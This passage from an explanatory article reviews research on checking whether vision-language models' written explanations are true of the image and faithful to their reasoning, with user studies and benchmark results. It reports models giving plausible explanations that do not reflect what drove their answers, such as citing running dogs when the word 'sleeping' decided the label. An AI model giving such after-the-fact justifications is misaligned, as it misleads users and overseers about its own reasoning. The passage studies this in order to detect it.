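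A further edit can often show whether an omission matters. In the ladder example, the researcher could keep the vest and remove the ladder. If the label went back to "neutral", it depended on both, and the explanation about the ladder was incomplete but partly faithful. If the label stayed at "entailment", the vest was enough without the ladder, and an explanation that mentioned only the ladder would be much harder to defend.

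## Can explanations be checked against the image instead of a reference?

Editing an input and rerunning the model can show what the model relied on, but this takes effort. A person deciding whether to trust a label may settle for checking whether the explanation is true of the image, which is easier. A second model that receives the image can attempt this check without a human-written explanation for comparison.

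He and colleagues developed two scores, Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness, for checking explanations against the image instead of a reference.

### Checking the details

To calculate Visual Fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes/no questions about the visible details it mentions, each worded so that "yes" confirms the detail. A vision-language model then answers the questions using the image. He et al. used GPT-4o for both steps.

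Visual Fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

Their instructions give the example of an explanation that a person is wearing a helmet because they are cycling on a busy street. "Is the street in the image busy with traffic?" is a good question, but asking whether the person is worried about head injuries is a bad one because a photograph can't show that. The score therefore covers the visible facts in an explanation but not the reasoning that links them to the answer.

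It also doesn't penalise omissions. The explanation for "noon" scored 0.50 because of false details such as the position of the sun, but leaving out the time on the clock didn't lower its score.

### Ruling out other answers

Contrastiveness is meant to catch such omissions. It rests on the idea that an explanation with all the relevant details should support the model's answer and none of the alternatives. The method first masks any mention of the possible answers, so that an explanation can't score well just by naming one. It then turns each possible answer into a sentence, and a text model estimates the probability that the masked explanation implies that sentence.

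Contrastiveness = P(model's answer) / sum of P over all possible answers

For the clock photograph, the probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and almost zero for dawn, so the score was 0.98 / 1.71, or about 0.57. The explanation fitted "afternoon", the correct label, nearly as well as "noon".

This calculation doesn't use the image. If the model had invented a clock showing twelve, Contrastiveness would have gone up, and only Visual Fidelity could have detected the invention. He and colleagues therefore also multiply the two scores.

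### Do the scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

He and colleagues tested the scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets. A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions about photographs require general knowledge, VizWiz has questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own phone pictures, and MMMU-Pro tests academic knowledge. The answers and explanations came from LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, which are all old models now. The researchers prompted the models for explanations and didn't fine-tune them on human-written ones.

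The table shows how much higher each score was, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. Simulatability here means how strongly the explanation implies the model's answer, with the answer masked.

| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |
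| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

He and colleagues say their scores almost always do better than older ones. The product has the best average, but Visual Fidelity alone barely beats simulatability, which ignores the image.

On VizWiz, GPT-4o's wrong answers had a higher average product than its right ones, partly because some valid answers were missing from the answer key. For instance, GPT-4o identified one skyline as downtown Toronto, but the accepted answers were phrases like "tall buildings". An annotator looked at 20 of GPT-4o's answers that were marked wrong but had a Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 valid. For LLaVA, only 3 of 20 were valid. The other 17 were wrong, even though the checker had confirmed nearly everything in their explanations.

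A developer can sometimes judge whether an answer is right just as well without the explanation. On A-OKVQA, the probability that LLaVA assigned to its own answer was 0.252 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. That probability also estimated the chance of being right more accurately than any of the explanation scores did. But on the harder MMMU-Pro questions, the gap was only 0.055, compared with 0.090 for the product.

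### What people do with the scores

He and colleagues then showed people a question with LLaVA's answer and explanation, but not the photograph, and asked whether the answer was right. Each condition had 30 participants, who judged 10 questions each. LLaVA was wrong on half of the questions, and participants could say they were unsure. These are the results for A-OKVQA:

| Shown with the explanation | Correct judgments | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected |
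|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Visual Fidelity in words | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |

(The first column leaves out "unsure" responses.)

The product reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points, but a random number reduced it by 10, so about two thirds of the reduction might come from seeing any score, perhaps because it reminds people that the explanation could be wrong. But the random number also made people reject more right answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. With the product, they believed fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones.

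The last row replaces the Visual Fidelity percentage with a short list of details the checker did and didn't confirm. This helped on VizWiz too, where accuracy was 69.1% with the list, 64.7% with the percentage and 59.4% with the explanation alone.

He and colleagues recruited crowd workers with university degrees and did not recruit people with visual impairments. They say the scores need extensive testing with blind and low-vision users, who may have more practice at judging descriptions they can't verify.

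A follow-up study revealed the answer, the explanation and the scores one at a time. Pooling its seven A-OKVQA groups, people were willing to judge 29% of the answers before they read the explanation and 76% afterwards. Their judgments were right 59% of the time before and 61% after. The explanations made people much more willing to decide but barely improved their decisions. (Some people may have held back at first because they knew more information was coming, and only the final stage earned a bonus.)

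### Clinicians and convincing explanations

Written explanations can mislead even people who see the image. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge an AI's suggestions about chest X-rays. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

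This study's written explanations came from a model trained to imitate explanations in radiology reports, so the study resembles the work on fine-tuned models in *e-ViL* more closely than He and colleagues' study does.

When the AI was wrong, participants were less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap (by 6.2 points) or with both (by 7.3 points). Across all the X-rays, the four conditions didn't differ significantly, partly because being more willing to agree with the AI helps when it is right. In *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, a thesis that includes this study, Kayser (2025) says that overreliance on language led to more diagnostic errors, but that is clear only for the X-rays on which the AI was wrong.

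Participants still ranked the version with written explanations highest on average. They thought the heatmap version was 17% less accurate, although both used the same predictions.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, whether or not the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. This is a problem for Visual Fidelity, because an accurate description of the X-ray would score well even if the suggestion was wrong. Showing that high score next to the explanation could make people trust the wrong suggestion even more.

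When the explanation was as accurate as the suggestion, participants did best with both a heatmap and text, 6.3 points better than with no explanation. People may therefore benefit from being able to compare a written claim with the evidence. Similarly, the 208 crowd workers in Sun's fact-checking experiment found the underlying documents more useful than the AI's explanations. Workers who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, and the rest tended to use the documents.

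### Right answers with unsupported explanations

Explanations of charts are easier to check than explanations of photographs, because many of their claims are numbers. In *Beyond Answer Correctness*, Dahiya and Saini tested a vision-language model on 200 chart questions. Of the responses with a correct answer, 87.1% contained claims that the chart didn't support. After they trained the model in two stages, first to handle charts well and then to keep to what the charts show, that share fell to 35.7%.

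A response counts as a failure if it contains even one unsupported claim, so longer responses are more likely to fail. If each response made ten independent claims, and each claim had an 18.5% chance of being unsupported, 87% of responses would fail. Training that only shortened the responses would also lower the failure rate, so it would help to know the share of individual claims that were unsupported.

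Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) do check individual numbers in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*. They trained small models with rewards for identifying the chart type, writing out the chart's data as a table, and reasoning in steps similar to a reference. They then counted how many numbers cited in the reasoning differed by more than 5% from every value in the chart's real data.

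| Charts | Prompting only | Fine-tuning on worked reasoning | Training with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (familiar type) | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| EvoChart (unfamiliar) | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| ChartQAPro (unfamiliar) | 46% | 41% | 34% |

The rewards helped most on charts unlike those in the training data, although a third of the numbers on ChartQAPro were still unsupported. The measure is lenient, because a number only has to match some value in the chart. In one example, the question was about the third-highest line, the United States, but the fine-tuned model chose China. China's values would have counted as supported if the model had read them correctly.

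Another option is to correct the explanation as the model writes it. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a detector checks each step that describes the image. When a step fails, the model rewrites it and continues from there. The method needed no training and reduced the rate of false descriptions without making the answers less accurate.

### Nine systems for medical images

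*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine systems from MediaEval Medico 2025, a competition to answer and explain questions about images from inside the digestive tract. Most teams fine-tuned an existing vision-language model by training a small number of added parameters. A language model scored the explanations from 0 to 1 on several qualities.

Clarity varied less between the teams than faithfulness did. The winning system scored 0.90 for clarity and 0.74 for faithfulness, while the fourth-placed one scored 0.82 and 0.27. A reader who couldn't see the image might have found the two systems' explanations about equally good.

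The winning system generated further questions, such as where a finding was and what colour it was, before writing its explanation. The runner-up, described in *Multi-Task Learning for Visually Grounded Reasoning in Gastrointestinal VQA* (Safwan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), was trained jointly to answer, explain and mark the relevant region of the image. It scored only 0.52 for faithfulness. We can't conclude that generating further questions works better, because the systems differed in many other ways.

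The scores also need caution because the judge was a text-only model that couldn't compare the explanations with the images, and clinicians did not validate its scores at scale. Explanations about whether a finding was present averaged 0.099 for correctness. Yet when the same judge scored the competition's separate answering task, that type of question was one of the easiest, with an average of 0.929. The two tasks involved different sets of systems and different scoring instructions, but the gap is large enough to justify checking the judge before concluding that the explanations were poor.

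### Where the checker can go wrong

A checker that receives the image makes mistakes too. Three experts reviewed 210 of the questions generated for Visual Fidelity for He and colleagues, and judged 95.2% of the questions appropriate and 95.0% of the checker's answers correct. Even at that accuracy, an explanation with five details has a 23% chance of at least one wrong verdict if the errors are independent.

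Agreement on whole explanations was weaker. He and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between two experts, but only 0.51 and 0.49 between each expert and Visual Fidelity. Part of the difference arises because the experts failed an explanation for a single false detail, whereas an explanation passed under Visual Fidelity if at least half of its details were confirmed.

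The wording of the questions could bias the scores, because "yes" always confirms a detail and a checker that tends to say yes will score every explanation highly. Llama 3.2 Vision would probably be a poor checker, since it answered "entailment" for more than 80% of items with a black image. Adding some questions about details known to be absent would reveal whether a checker tends to say yes.

GPT-4o also checked itself for some of these results, and a model that does this might repeat its own mistakes. The limited evidence is reassuring. When Qwen2.5-VL checked its own A-OKVQA explanations, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than when GPT-4o checked them (0.131 versus 0.080).

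The choice of checker still matters. Uppaal and colleagues compared four models with human annotators on 300 examples. Claude 4 Sonnet's judgments of whether descriptions matched the image had a correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' judgments, while LLaVA-NeXT's had a correlation of only 0.45.

Errors would particularly distort the scores of the fine-tuned models in this field, because their explanations are short. If an explanation mentions only one visible detail, one wrong verdict changes its Visual Fidelity from 1 to 0.

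### Why a fallible checker can still be more useful than a reference

Checking an explanation against the image works on a new photograph because it doesn't require a reference explanation. BERTScore does require one, and someone deciding whether to trust an answer doesn't normally have it. If they did, they would already know the correct answer. BERTScore can therefore help only with test questions, and even there it agrees weakly with human raters.

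Checking an explanation against the image can also show the user which claim is wrong, which a BERTScore of 0.87 can't do. For example, a warning that the checker found no shadows in the photograph gives a blind user something specific to ask about, or a reason to take another picture.

### True of the image, but not the reason

None of this shows that an explanation is faithful. The model that relied on the word "sleeping" explained its label by saying that the dogs are running. A checker would confirm this, so Visual Fidelity would be 1. Contrastiveness would probably be high as well, because running dogs aren't asleep.

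The model that mistook the grass for water would score lower. Its explanation that the dogs are swimming would get a Visual Fidelity of 0, even though it describes the mistake that led to the label. The faithful explanation "The sentence contains the word 'sleeping'" has no visible details to ask about, so its score would be undefined.

The names of these measures can be confusing. Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" for whether the written steps match the image, and Dahiya and Saini use "faithfulness" in much the same way. Uppaal and colleagues recognise that steps that match the image may not show how the model reached its answer, because a model can go straight from its internal features to an answer and write the steps as a justification.

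In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues inserted cues into the inputs of six medical models. They found that the opposite mismatch is also possible, because a model could acknowledge a cue without its explanation being grounded in the image.

Ding and colleagues developed a test that, like Visual Fidelity, extracts the visual details an explanation cites. It then edits those details with an image generator and runs the model again. If an explanation cites a clock as evidence that a photograph was taken at noon, Visual Fidelity checks whether the clock is in the image, while this test removes or alters the clock and checks whether the answer changes. Ding and colleagues tried it on 120 questions with several models, and many cited details failed the test. It could also expose the model that relied on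 the word "sleeping", because editing the dogs wouldn't change that model's label.
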